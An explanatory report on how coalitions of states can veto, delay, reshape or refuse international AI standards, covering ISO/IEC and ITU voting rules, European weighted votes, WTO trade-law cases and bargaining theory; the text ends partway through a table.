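# How coalitions of states block or shape international technical standards for AI

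## What international standards are and how they gain force

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions for a product, process or service. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives everyday examples: the dimensions and strength tests of shipping containers, the symbols on car dashboards, Wi-Fi, and bank cards that work in almost any country. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) together accounted for about 85% of international product standards as of 2010.

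International standards bodies adopt texts by consensus or by ballot, so a united group of members can sometimes block, delay or change a text. Governments now have more reason to try. In the Brookings Institution report *Small Yards, Big Tents*, Kerry (2024) notes that the United States, China and the European Union (EU) have all called standards critical to their artificial intelligence (AI) strategies.

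ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is probably the best-known AI standard so far. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation rather than to any particular AI model. The organisation must assign roles, run a process for handling risk, and keep improving both at each stage of AI development, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Two companion standards add an eight-step method for assessing the impact of an AI system (ISO/IEC 42005) and rules on the competence of the auditors who check management systems (ISO/IEC 42006). A certificate under 42001 shows customers that a company has procedures in place, but it doesn't measure what the company's models can do.

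Standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would also have to cover compute reporting and evaluations. Compute reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or how much a data centre holds. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and a standard would have to specify which operations count. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A standard would set the test method so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results.

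### Who sits in each body

The ITU counts 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members. Companies do much of the technical drafting, but only the states have formal votes.

ISO and IEC admit one organisation per country, the national body, and let each country decide what kind of organisation it is. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States, is an independent nonprofit. Industry leads the work done through ANSI, and the federal government takes part mainly as a convenor and as one stakeholder among others, according to Kerry. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is a state agency under the State Administration for Market Regulation, which answers to the State Council. In practice the two systems differ a little less than this suggests, since Chinese companies do most of the drafting,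 though under the direction of ministries. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, SC 42, has 48 national bodies as participating members.

The members of the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) are individual engineers and firms, who write and approve its standards, and countries have no seats.

A coalition of states therefore works differently in the ITU than in ISO and IEC. In the ITU, ministries or telecoms regulators can agree on a line and vote for it. In ISO and IEC, the same agreement has to pass through the national bodies. The Chinese government can instruct its national body, SAC, but the US government has to persuade ANSI, whose position comes out of discussion among American firms and experts. A US administration that joined a coalition with other governments might find that ANSI did not follow. Because national bodies cast the votes in an ISO ballot,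 some of the "no" votes listed by country may reflect an industry's wishes rather than a government's.

A government can act in the IEEE only through people and companies, by encouraging or paying them to take part. The United States Studies Centre reports that the Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send to standards bodies or how many proposals they submit. The White House's 2024 plan for carrying out its standards strategy also called for incentives to take part.

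### From proposal to publication

An ISO or IEC standard goes through six stages. Someone, usually a national body, proposes new work, and the relevant committee votes on whether to accept it. Experts nominated by the national bodies then write a working draft in a working group. The committee circulates a committee draft for comment, more than once if members still disagree. An enquiry draft then goes to national bodies both inside and outside the committee for vote and comment. A final draft goes to a last vote, when technical changes are no longer possible, and the standard is then published. Each ballot has its own threshold, which determines how large a blocking group must be.

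Between ballots, these bodies work by consensus, which here means general agreement without sustained opposition on substance from an important party. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, so a lone objector can lose. But the chair judges whether opposition is sustained and which parties are important, so a few determined members may have more influence than their votes alone would give them.

Developing a standard often takes 18 to 36 months, according to the ITU, which considers this too slow for the current generation of AI agents. Committees continually review and revise published standards, so a group that loses in one edition can try again in the next.

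### Veto, delay, reshaping and refusal

People tend to use "blocking" loosely for several things a coalition might do. It helps to distinguish four of them, because they require different numbers of states and have different results.

- In a veto, enough members vote no, or object firmly enough to prevent consensus, and the text dies.
- In a delay, members keep a text alive but unfinished, for instance by disputing its scope or asking for another round of comments. A two-year delay may do as much damage to an AI standard as a veto, if the models it was written for have gone out of use.
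- Reshaping is a bargain. Members let the text through once the others have changed its scope, definitions or requirements.
- Refusal comes after adoption. A state or its firms decline to use the published standard, and follow another one or none.

States veto, delay or reshape a standard inside the standards body, and their ability to do so depends on its rules. A state can also refuse to adopt a standard at home, which it can do without allies. The disadvantages of refusing depend on how much force the standard has gained since publication.

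### How a voluntary text gains force

Some of a standard's force is commercial. According to Kerry, the main test of a standard's quality is whether the market adopts it, and a firm that ignores a widely used standard may have products that do not work with other firms' products or may lack a certificate its customers want.

Governments can give standards legal or commercial force. They can copy a standard into a law or regulation, whole or with changes. In the EU, the Commission can request "harmonised" standards, and firms that follow them are presumed to comply with the matching EU law. Governments are also large buyers, and a ministry can make a standard compulsory for anyone who wants a contract by writing it into the purchasing terms, without passing a law. Suppliers who meet those terms then have little reason to keep a second version of the product for other customers. The United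 States Studies Centre recommends that governments consider building international standards into procurement.

Trade law works differently, because it can put pressure on a state that never wanted the standard. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, usually called the TBT Agreement, covers all industrial and agricultural products. It distinguishes a technical regulation, which lays down characteristics of products or the methods of making them and is mandatory, from a standard, which covers similar ground and is not. Article 2.4 ties the two together. The WTO Appellate Body, which was set up to hear appeals in trade disputes, reproduced the article in full in its 2012 report on *US–Tuna II*, and it comes apart into three pieces:

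- The duty arises where a country needs a technical regulation and relevant international standards already exist "or their completion is imminent".
- The country must then use those standards, or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis for" its regulation.
- It may depart from them where they would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective. The article mentions climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as possible reasons.

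Article 2.5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments an incentive to follow international standards. If a regulation accords with the relevant standard, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a challenger has to prove otherwise.

These provisions give each of the four acts a legal consequence. If a veto succeeds, there is no international standard to follow, and each government has more freedom to write its own rules. Delay has the same effect as long as completion is not imminent. Reshaping changes the standard that every regulating country will later have to build on, including countries that took no part in negotiating it. Only refusal can conflict with the duty to build on the standard, and a state with no rules of its own on the subject can refuse freely.

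### Sardines and the outvoted minority

The leading case on refusal to follow an international standard concerns tinned sardines. A 1989 European Communities (EC) regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as "preserved sardines". Peru exported another species, *Sardinops sagax*, and complained to the WTO in March 2001 that the regulation kept its exporters from using the name (WTO, 2002). Peru relied on Codex Stan 94, a standard of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies run jointly. The standard allowed 20 other species to be called "sardines" with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines".

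The EC argued that a standard counts under Article 2.4 only if the international body adopted it by consensus. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in its September 2002 report. It cited an explanatory note in the TBT Agreement, which says that the international standards community works by consensus but that the agreement "covers also documents that are not based on consensus". The Appellate Body also noted that the ISO/IEC guide from which the treaty takes much of its vocabulary includes consensus in its definition of a standard, while the treaty's own definition does not. It took the omission to be deliberate.

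The court limited this conclusion to the TBT Agreement, leaving standards bodies free to require consensus in their own procedures. It also settled the definition without evidence that a minority had been outvoted. No one had shown that Codex Stan 94 lacked consensus, and the report of the Codex meeting that adopted it mentions no vote.

The rest of the report shows how hard it is for a government to refuse a standard once that standard counts. The EC argued that a regulation is based on a standard if the two have a "rational relationship". The WTO Appellate Body required a much closer one, and held that a regulation that contradicts a standard is not based on it. A government also may not follow only the parts it likes. The EC's regulation contradicted the standard because it followed the clause that reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus* but ignored the next clause,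 on qualified names.

Legislating early does not exempt a government either. The EC regulation was older than the TBT Agreement, but the judges still applied Article 2.4 to it. They agreed with the panel that members could otherwise avoid international standards simply by passing "preemptive measures". This suggests that if a government writes AI rules before any international standard exists, and the TBT Agreement covers those rules, a later standard could still create a duty to revise them.

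The remaining question was whether the exception applied. The EC said that it was protecting consumers, market transparency and fair competition, and Peru accepted these as legitimate aims. The EC's argument depended on European consumers understanding "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, and the panel found that the evidence did not establish this for most member states. On appeal, the judges moved the burden of proof from the EC to Peru but found that Peru had met it, according to the UN treaty portal InforMEA.

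The sardines case also shows that anyone who wants to reshape a standard has to win the final wording, because an understanding reached during drafting may carry no weight afterwards. According to the EC, a late draft of Codex Stan 94 listed the common name of a species as a separate option, which would have let a country insist on that name and keep the word "sardines" off the tin. The final text merged this option with the one on qualified names. The EC wanted the earlier draft to guide the interpretation, but the WTO Appellate Body relied on the adopted text and found support in the French version, which lacked a comma.

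States that lose a ballot on a standard can still be constrained by it at home. If they regulate the same products, they must base their rules on the standard or be ready to defend any departure with evidence. This gives them more reason to fight a draft inside the standards body and, if they are too few to veto it, to settle for changing its content.

### Tuna and the closed club

*US–Tuna II* dealt with the opposite problem, a standard from a group that not every country could join. Mexico brought the case in October 2008, complaining that American rules in effect kept the label "dolphin-safe" off Mexican tuna (USTR, *Measures Concerning the Importation, Marketing and Sale of Tuna and Tuna Products*). It said the United States should have based its labelling rules on a definition and certification scheme under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a treaty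 to which both countries belonged.

The panel that first heard the dispute accepted the AIDCP scheme as a relevant international standard but found that Mexico had not shown it to be effective and appropriate for the American objectives. The WTO Appellate Body kept the result but rejected the finding that the scheme was a relevant international standard. It held that an international standard must come from a body with recognised activities in standardization "whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all Members" of the WTO. The AIDCP failed this test because a body that limits membership in advance to some WTO members is not open.

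Other parts of the test are easy to pass. The body need not be a formal organisation, standards need not be its main business, and a single standard may be enough. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on a trade-law blog, describes the ruling as combining a broad definition of who can write an international standard with closer checks on the quality of the process. Those checks draw on principles that the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade had agreed, including transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, and attention to the concerns of developing countries.

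Ten years after *EC–Sardines*, the WTO Appellate Body expressly left open whether an *international* standard must also rest on consensus, because the American appeal did not require an answer. The earlier ruling stands, but an outvoted minority has a somewhat better argument than it alone would suggest, especially if the majority adopted a text over loud objections.

If the few states with frontier AI developers agreed on an evaluation standard among themselves and restricted who could join, they might finish sooner than ISO would and make fewer concessions. But other WTO members would have no duty under Article 2.4 to use the standard, and the group's own regulations could not benefit from the presumption in Article 2.5. ISO, IEC and the ITU should easily meet the test of open membership. The IEEE fits the wording less clearly because its members are people and firms.

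### How far trade law reaches

Article 2.4 probably would not apply to all the standards that matter for frontier AI. The TBT Agreement covers products and production methods. Its explanatory note excludes services, though the ISO/IEC definition of a standard includes them, and developers supply many of their most capable models as a remote service. A rule also counts as a technical regulation only if it lays down characteristics of an identifiable product or related production methods. A mandatory safety test for AI software sold inside a device might well qualify. A duty to report training compute looks more like a rule about company conduct, and the sardine and tuna cases give little guidance on such rules.

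Enforcement has weakened too. Hart and Murrill (2021) explain in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, written for the US Congress, that WTO rules have had unusual force for international law because members can take each other to dispute settlement. The United States came to object to how the judges used that power, and in February 2020 the USTR accused the Appellate Body of "erroneous interpretations" and persistent overreach. According to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*, the body is unable to hear appeals, and 27 of the 164 WTO members were in a substitute appeal arrangement as of August 2023. Outside that arrangement, a government that loses before a panel can stall the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body.

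According to the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* page, members raise "specific trade concerns" about one another's laws in the WTO's committee on technical barriers, usually after a government has given notice of a new measure. A state that has refused an international standard can expect to be asked why there, but the committee cannot order it to change its decision.

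## How many votes block a standard

In ISO and IEC, opponents can defeat a draft standard with slightly more than a quarter of the votes. In the ITU, a single government can stop a text under one of the two approval procedures. The European standards bodies weight votes by country, so the outcome depends on which members object as well as how many.

The 21st edition of the ISO and IEC directives for technical work, published in July, came into force on 5 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). This single text replaces the older directives and the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, the joint information technology committee to which SC 42 belongs (ISO, 2026). In joint committees each country has one vote, even if it sends different organisations to ISO and IEC.

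### Starting new work

National bodies can join a committee as P-members, which take part and have a duty to vote, or as O-members, which observe and may comment. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve a proposal for a new standard. At least five of those in favour must also offer experts to write it, or at least four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members.

Abstentions do not count in this ballot. A no vote does not count either unless the national body gives a written reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is a good one, so opposing new work takes little effort. If all 48 of SC 42's P-members voted, it would take 17 no votes to block a project, because with only 16 against, the other 32 would be exactly the two-thirds needed to approve it.

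Withholding experts is a much weaker tactic. Any five supporters can supply them, and the rules for approving new work don't require experts from companies that build frontier models. If the United States and China both withheld their experts, that wouldn't formally stop a project, although the standard might be worse. If very few P-members have the relevant industry or knowledge, the committee can ask the technical management board, which oversees all the committees, to let fewer than five members supply experts. A few countries with frontier developers could use this exception to staff a project by themselves, but they would still need two-thirds of the votes to start it.

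### A worked ballot

National bodies outside the committee also vote once the text is mature, and the same two tests apply to the enquiry draft and to the final draft:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative.

Suppose that 36 P-members and 4 other national bodies vote. The draft fails the first test if 13 P-members vote against it, because the remaining 23 are less than two-thirds of 36. It fails the second test if any 11 of the 40 voters oppose it, because 11 is more than a quarter of 40. Failing either test defeats the draft, so opponents need only 11 votes.

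More generally, let P be the number of P-members voting and Q the number of other national bodies voting. Opponents can block a standard on the first test if more than P/3 of the P-members vote no, and on the second if more than (P + Q)/4 of all voters do. The second threshold is lower when Q is below P/3, which in this example means fewer than 12 outside voters. In most committees, the second test is probably easier for a blocking coalition to use.

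Abstentions help a draft's opponents. If 4 of the 40 voters abstain, only 36 votes count, and 10 negatives defeat the draft instead of 11. The directives encourage a national body to abstain when it has no national consensus or lacks expert input on a ballot. Many may be in that position on frontier AI because the field is so new. A blocking coalition that can't persuade a hesitant country to vote no can still benefit by persuading it to abstain.

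Negative votes without technical comments do not count. If 2 of the 11 opponents in the example had sent no technical comments, the count would be 9 negatives out of 38 votes, and the draft would pass. When it is unclear whether a comment is technical, the committee's manager has to contact the national body within two weeks, and an unresolved dispute goes to the technical management board. A government with a political objection therefore needs someone who can put it in technical terms.

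A national body cannot vote yes on condition that the text is changed. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it must vote no and give its reasons, and the committee must then make every attempt to resolve the negative vote. This makes the enquiry ballot the main opportunity to reshape a standard. At the final ballot, a coalition can only accept or reject the whole text. There may be no final ballot, because a draft that passes the enquiry ballot and needs no technical changes goes directly to publication.

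### Which groups could block SC 42

If all 48 P-members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, 13 negative votes would defeat a draft on the quarter test and 17 on the two-thirds test. Outside votes in favour would raise the 13, and eight of them would raise it to 15. But 17 P-members could still block the draft, however many outsiders supported it.

Some familiar groups are too small to reach 13 no votes, including the G7, which has seven countries. BRICS, the group formed around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has ten members, or eleven counting Saudi Arabia, so it would fall short even if all of them were P-members and voted no. The United States and China together would need 11 more votes. The 27 EU countries could block a standard without allies if about half of them sat on the committee and voted no.

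Low turnout would change this. When only 27 votes count, seven negatives are enough, so the G7 could block a draft if 21 of the 48 P-members abstained. Attendance at the parent committee gives some idea of who might vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 P-members for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, and in a ballot of 25 the blocking number is also seven. Ten of the listed countries belong to the EU and seven to the G7, with three in both groups. All five original BRICS countries were listed, but they would have needed two more votes. National bodies join each committee separately, so the active members of SC 42 may differ.

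A coalition can also bring in new voters. A national body may become a P-member of a committee at any time, as several did before the ballots on OOXML, Microsoft's office document format. A national body can also vote on a draft without joining the committee. Suppose eight of SC 42's P-members opposed a text and the other 40 supported it. The eight would lose, but if six national bodies from outside the committee also voted no, there would be 14 negatives out of 54 votes, just over a quarter.

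These figures show what a group could do if all its members voted the same way, which is hard to arrange when some of the governments cannot instruct their national bodies. The directives do not allow proxy voting, and while a draft is out for ballot, members may not circulate their positions through the official online tools or formally discuss the text in official meetings. A coalition therefore has to persuade members before the ballot or through other channels, such as contacts between ministries.

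### After a defeat

After a failed ballot, the committee can revise the text and ballot it again, cancel the project, or publish a lower-status document that is easier to approve.

| Document | Approval test | Negative votes that stop it, if all 48 P-members vote and nobody else does |
|---|---|---|
| New work proposal | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and five offering experts | 17 |
| International Standard (enquiry or final draft) | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 13 |
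| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 17 |
| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of P-members voting | 24 |
| Technical Report | Simple majority of P-members voting | 24 |

A Technical Specification is meant for a subject that is still developing, or for a draft that failed as an International Standard. It can be approved even if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. Between 13 and 16 opposing P-members of SC 42 could therefore stop a standard for evaluating frontier models from becoming an International Standard, but the majority could publish much the same text as a Technical Specification. A Technical Specification can still contain requirements, so a government could refer to it in a law or a purchasing contract.

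A Publicly Available Specification is harder still to block, because a simple majority of the P-members voting can adopt it. Committees can use one when the market urgently needs a document, and it lasts for six years at most. An outside organisation may already have published the text, in which case the committee's chair can start the ballot. A group of AI companies or government institutes could in principle write an evaluation method elsewhere and bring it to SC 42 for adoption. A Technical Report also needs only a simple majority, but it contains only information.

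This weakens the veto, but the veto still has some value. The lesser documents carry less weight than a full standard, and neither kind of specification may conflict with an existing International Standard. A coalition that wins the 13 votes gains time and some bargaining power, and the majority must choose between a compromise and a weaker document now.

### Delay and the new deadline

Before the enquiry ballot, sustained opposition can hold up consensus, but under the directives it is "not akin to a right to veto". If the chair and the committee's other leaders find that the opposition does not come from an important part of the interests concerned, they record it and carry on. Otherwise they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they are not obliged to succeed. If it is still doubtful whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of P-members can be enough to move it forward.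 Dissatisfied members may appeal.

Slowing a draft takes fewer members than blocking it. After each committee draft, the secretariat proposes what to do next. If it proposes a new draft or a move to the enquiry stage, any two P-members can object and force a discussion at a meeting. The draft circulates for at least eight weeks, the secretariat has four weeks to compile the comments, and the members have eight weeks to object. If the meeting doesn't settle the matter, another draft is due within 12 weeks. One such round can take 32 weeks, plus the wait for the meeting.

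Under the 2026 rules, ISO and IEC now automatically cancel any project that has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the final approval stage after 36. International Standards can have one extension of up to a year. ISO presented the change as a way to keep projects on schedule, and it may well do that, but it also lets opponents get a project cancelled by delaying it past a deadline. Four rounds of 32 weeks take 128 weeks, or nearly 30 months, which leaves almost no time to write the first draft.

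Two determined members could not be sure of delaying a standard past its deadline this way, because the chair could find that there was consensus without them or hold the two-thirds vote. They are more likely to succeed when the chair is reluctant to override them, or when they have enough sympathisers to make that vote uncertain.

### One government in the ITU

The ITU's study groups, which are committees of states and companies, prepare its standards, called Recommendations. There are two ways to approve a Recommendation, and the rules of procedure give it the same status either way (ITU, 2024).

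The alternative approval process is for texts that do not require a formal consultation of member states. According to a recent ITU draft of the procedure, it begins when a study group or one of its working parties consents to a draft text. The director of the standardization bureau then announces a four-week "last call", during which ITU member states and the companies and other organisations in the sector can comment. The edition that the ITU (2024) approved in January 2024 did not change this process.

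The traditional process applies where a Recommendation has policy or regulatory implications, and it has three steps:

1. The study group decides that the draft is mature, which the rules call "determination".
2. The director asks the member states whether the study group may consider approval. At least 70% of those that give a clear answer must agree, though the process also goes ahead if nobody answers.
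3. The study group meets, and the member states present must approve the text unopposed.

The number of states needed to block a text at the second step depends on how many reply. If ten do, four can stop the text from going forward at that meeting. If all 194 member states replied, it would take 59. At the third step, a single delegation can block the text.

A delegation also has milder options. It can let the text pass with its reservations noted in an annex to the Recommendation, or abstain, in which case the meeting does not count it as present. It can also ask during the meeting for more time, which gives it four weeks to send a formal objection. If it objects, the matter returns to the study group, whose chair can restart the consultation without a new determination. If the study group still can't agree, the text can go to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA),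 the conference of member states that governs this part of the ITU. A state that objects alone can therefore delay a Recommendation and bargain over it, but may have to object more than once.

Governments have reason to contest which of the two routes a draft takes. The route can still change after a study group has consented to a draft under the alternative process, so a government that dislikes the text can argue that it has regulatory implications and belongs under the traditional process. A Recommendation on reporting training compute to public authorities would be an obvious candidate for this argument, though one on the format of a data file might not be.

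Members that want to reshape a text also have to act early. A change at the approval meeting that would have a major impact on the Recommendation's intent normally postpones approval to another meeting. After approval, the study group should not usually seek amendments for at least two years, unless they add to what the members agreed or correct a significant error.

### The weighted vote in Europe

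The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write most of the standards that the European Commission requests. Both try to reach unanimity first. If that fails, under the regulations that CEN-CENELEC (2026) issued in January, a CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes, with a fixed weight for each country. Neither counts abstentions.

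If 30 CEN members voted, 14 could block a text by number alone. A smaller group could also block it if its members represented more than 35% of the population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is made up of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In a ballot among EEA members, they would need only one more medium-sized country, such as the Netherlands, to block a text.

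Members from outside the EEA have less power over work that the Commission has requested. Since July 2023, an EU regulation has reserved decisions on this work for the national bodies of EEA countries (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). CEN and CENELEC therefore now count each such ballot twice, once for all members and once for those from the EEA. If the EEA members approve a text and the full membership does not, it passes, so a coalition that relies on outside members can't block a harmonised standard. If the full membership approves a text and the EEA members do not, the technical board tries to find a consensus, and if it can't, the EEA members decide by weighted vote.

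Losing a vote also has greater consequences in CEN and CENELEC than in ISO. ISO members may adopt an international standard as a national one, but they do not have to. When a European standard passes the count of all members, every member must implement it, including those that voted no. If it passes only the EEA count, members outside the EEA must implement it only if they voted in favour. Once a project begins, members must also not publish national standards that would undermine it. A country that dislikes a draft therefore has more reason to fight it during the ballot, because its national body cannot ignore the result.

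### Population, tonnage and technical capability

None of these rules gives a country extra votes for having the technology that the standard covers. CEN's population test favours large countries whether or not they have AI developers. ISO comes a little closer to rewarding expertise by requiring offers of experts for new work, but five offers from almost anywhere are enough. In the IEEE, a country's strong industry can gain votes, but its government does not control them.

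Shipping has a rule that does take capability into account. Several conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment adopted by the members enters into force on a set date unless enough countries object. Objections can also block an amendment if they come from countries that together hold a large enough share of the world's merchant tonnage. A handful of countries with very large ship registries, such as Panama and Liberia, could therefore stop a change that most countries support.

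The rule makes some practical sense, because a shipping standard that the main registries reject would not cover much of the world's fleet. An equivalent rule for AI might count each country's share of advanced computing power. The few states that host frontier developers could then veto a standard by themselves. In ISO and IEC they need allies, and a group of countries with no frontier developers can defeat a text that every major developer supports. States with frontier developers get their advantage from outside the vote, mainly from being able to do without the standard.

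### Chairs, scope, cost and the habit of not voting

Much of the power in a standards committee doesn't come from votes. Chairs have no vote and are supposed to set aside their national position, but they judge consensus, can decide to skip the committee draft, and choose what happens after an enquiry ballot. The committee's secretariat nominates the chair, and for a subcommittee, two-thirds of the P-members voting in the parent committee must approve the nominee. In SC 42, ANSI, the American national body, holds the secretariat, and Wael Diab is chair until the end of 2027, according to ISO. The new directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. The secretariat and chair also review each proposal for new work before the ballot and may add their own recommendations. How far any of this favours American positions depends on how the chair and secretariat use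 their discretion, which can't be determined from the rules.

Scope can decide a dispute before anyone votes on a draft. SC 42's scope is standardization in the area of artificial intelligence, so it would be hard to argue that frontier models fall outside it. The scope of an individual project is easier to contest. Expanding it takes two-thirds of the P-members voting, so 17 of SC 42's 48 P-members could, for instance, stop a standard on testing AI systems from being expanded to cover dangerous capabilities.

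Which committee leads also matters. When two ISO committees write a standard together, only the lead committee's P-members count in the two-thirds test, and the other committee's P-members count only in the quarter test, according to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA). ISO has been reviewing this arrangement because it limits how far ballots reflect joint decisions. SC 42 already shares a working group on AI in health informatics with ISO's health informatics committee, which leads the group.

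To keep a seat, national bodies must pay for their experts' travel and time. Hosts must not charge for attendance and should offer remote access where they can, which helps poorer countries. But a P-member that misses two committee meetings in a row and has no experts in the technical work, or that fails to vote, can lose its status. It then votes on drafts as an ordinary outside voter and cannot vote on whether new work begins. A coalition of countries with few AI specialists might have enough votes for one ballot but still struggle to follow a project for three years.

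Members often avoid voting, so a text can fail without anyone counting the opposition. At the 2024 WTSA in New Delhi, several proposals did not gain consensus, according to the DNS Research Federation, which studies internet governance. One would have removed the assembly's resolution on country-code domain names, such as ".uk" and ".in". Two regional groups also wanted to amend the rules of procedure. RCC's *Proposed Modifications of Resolution 1* (2024), from a group of mostly former Soviet states, was meant to settle procedural questions that had come up in study groups. The Asia-Pacific group's proposal ended as an agreed "action" of the assembly, according to APT (2024), and ITU's *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions* still lists the 2022 version of the rules.

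## What bargaining theory predicts

A dozen or so national bodies may be able to defeat a draft in SC 42, but what they get in return for letting it pass depends on how much the draft's supporters would lose if it failed. Supporters who could do almost as well without the draft have little reason to make concessions. Political scientists and economists have modelled this kind of bargaining, mostly for products that have to work together.

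### When everyone wants a standard

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states negotiating over radio, telephones and satellites were mostly fighting over which point on the "Pareto frontier" to choose. The frontier is the set of outcomes where no state can do better without another doing worse. The states could all see that they would gain from an agreement, but each preferred a different one.

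A small game shows the problem. Country A has built its products around design X, and country B around design Y. Each chooses a design without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Both countries prefer either common design to a mismatch. If both use the same design, whether X or Y, neither gains by switching alone. The payoffs in the table don't determine which design they will pick. Game theorists used to call this game the battle of the sexes. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, Henry Farrell (2024) recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used it to argue that power matters more to the emergence of social rules than most economists think.

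One form of power is the ability to move first. If A writes X into law before the talks begin, B can only choose between getting 2 by adopting X and 1 by refusing, so it will adopt X. A large home market is a stronger advantage. If A has enough customers at home to get 3 from using X alone, it will use X whatever B does, and B again has to settle for 2. But if B would also get 3 from going its own way, both countries keep their own designs. Electrical plugs are an example. Countries would gain from a common plug, but switching would take hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries.

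The communications cases fit this pattern fairly well. States formed no regime for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from satellites, where power was lopsided and they shared no basic principles. They did create regimes for telecommunications and the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the dispute alone. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere, so even a weak state could disrupt a strong one's broadcasts. A coalition's objection has the most influence in such cases, because the powerful states need its cooperation for their own equipment to work.

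Frontier AI may not give a coalition that kind of leverage. A model doesn't stop working in one country because another country tests it differently. A mismatch is more likely to lead to duplicated testing, as it does for cars. According to *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010), American and European regulators agreed on a common crash-test dummy in June 2004 but went on using different ones. Manufacturers had to run at least two sets of tests, but they could still sell in both markets. In the game above, this would raise the payoff from a mismatch to nearly 2, so B would lose very little by refusing X, and A would lose less from B's refusal.

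Some safety rules may not be coordination problems. If a country benefits mainly from the precautions that other countries' developers take, it may want everyone else to follow a standard while its own firms ignore it. Manufacturers have little reason to depart from a plug standard once people have bought the plugs, but a safety standard of this kind would need someone to check compliance even after states had agreed on its text.

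### Early information and a single voice

American and European firms did not think ISO and IEC served them equally well, although power alone would predict similar success for the United States and Europe, since their markets are of similar size. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in five manufacturing industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. Large majorities on both sides of the Atlantic expected more standards to be written internationally, but 93% of the European respondents thought standards *should* be developed first and foremost at the international level, against 52% of the Americans.

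Büthe and Mattli explain the gap by how well each side's domestic institutions fit the international ones. A European country usually has a single national body with a hierarchy much like ISO's. That body tells the affected firms about proposals and is used to settling on one national position. The United States has several hundred competing organisations that write standards. They earn much of their income by selling standards, and they share what they know about international projects only with their members. American firms therefore tend to hear about a project later and have no reliable way to agree on a common position.

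States that join late lose influence over a standard because the committee settles its scope and basic principles first and does not normally reopen them. States also lose influence when their delegates contradict each other, because committees try to accommodate each national body's technical objections but cannot tell which of the conflicting ones to address.

The survey gives this some support. American firms said more often than European ones that the first draft of an international standard differed from their existing practice. If standards codified practice in the largest market, American firms should have reported such differences no more often than European ones. Most firms in each group rated early involvement as important to getting their way. These are the firms' own reports, from industries such as chemicals and steel, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

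In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), a summary of their later book, Büthe and Mattli go further and deny that influence in these bodies depends on states' economic power. This is probably too strong for frontier AI, because their argument assumes that firms have to follow the resulting standards. Manufacturers often did, because countries such as India and Brazil increasingly used international standards in regulation, and a firm that ignored them risked losing those markets. A frontier AI developer that loses in committee faces similar pressure only if large buyers or regulators adopt the standard.

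Bargaining theory suggests that a blocking coalition would do better to agree on a position when someone proposes a project than to wait for the ballot. Twelve national bodies that first confer when the enquiry draft arrives can still defeat it, but others will have chosen its scope and definitions. Agreeing early is probably easier for China than for the United States.

### When the large markets agree

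Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, puts more weight on markets. Companies that sell worldwide prefer to build to one set of rules, and they have most reason to follow the rules of their largest markets. In *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* (2005), Drezner argued that great powers harmonise standards effectively when they act together. When they disagree, each tries to recruit as many allies as it can, and countries converge on more than one set of standards. He tested the argument on money laundering and genetically modified organisms.

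His later typology adds the position of everyone else. The great powers in it are the United States and the EU, and Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007), a critical review, sets out the four outcomes:

| Do the great powers agree? | Other states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not strongly opposed | Harmonised standards, which work worldwide |
| Yes | Opposed | Club standards, set in a smaller forum |
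| No | Grouped as allies of one side or the other | Rival standards |
| No | Widely divided | Sham standards, which exist on paper and which nobody can enforce |

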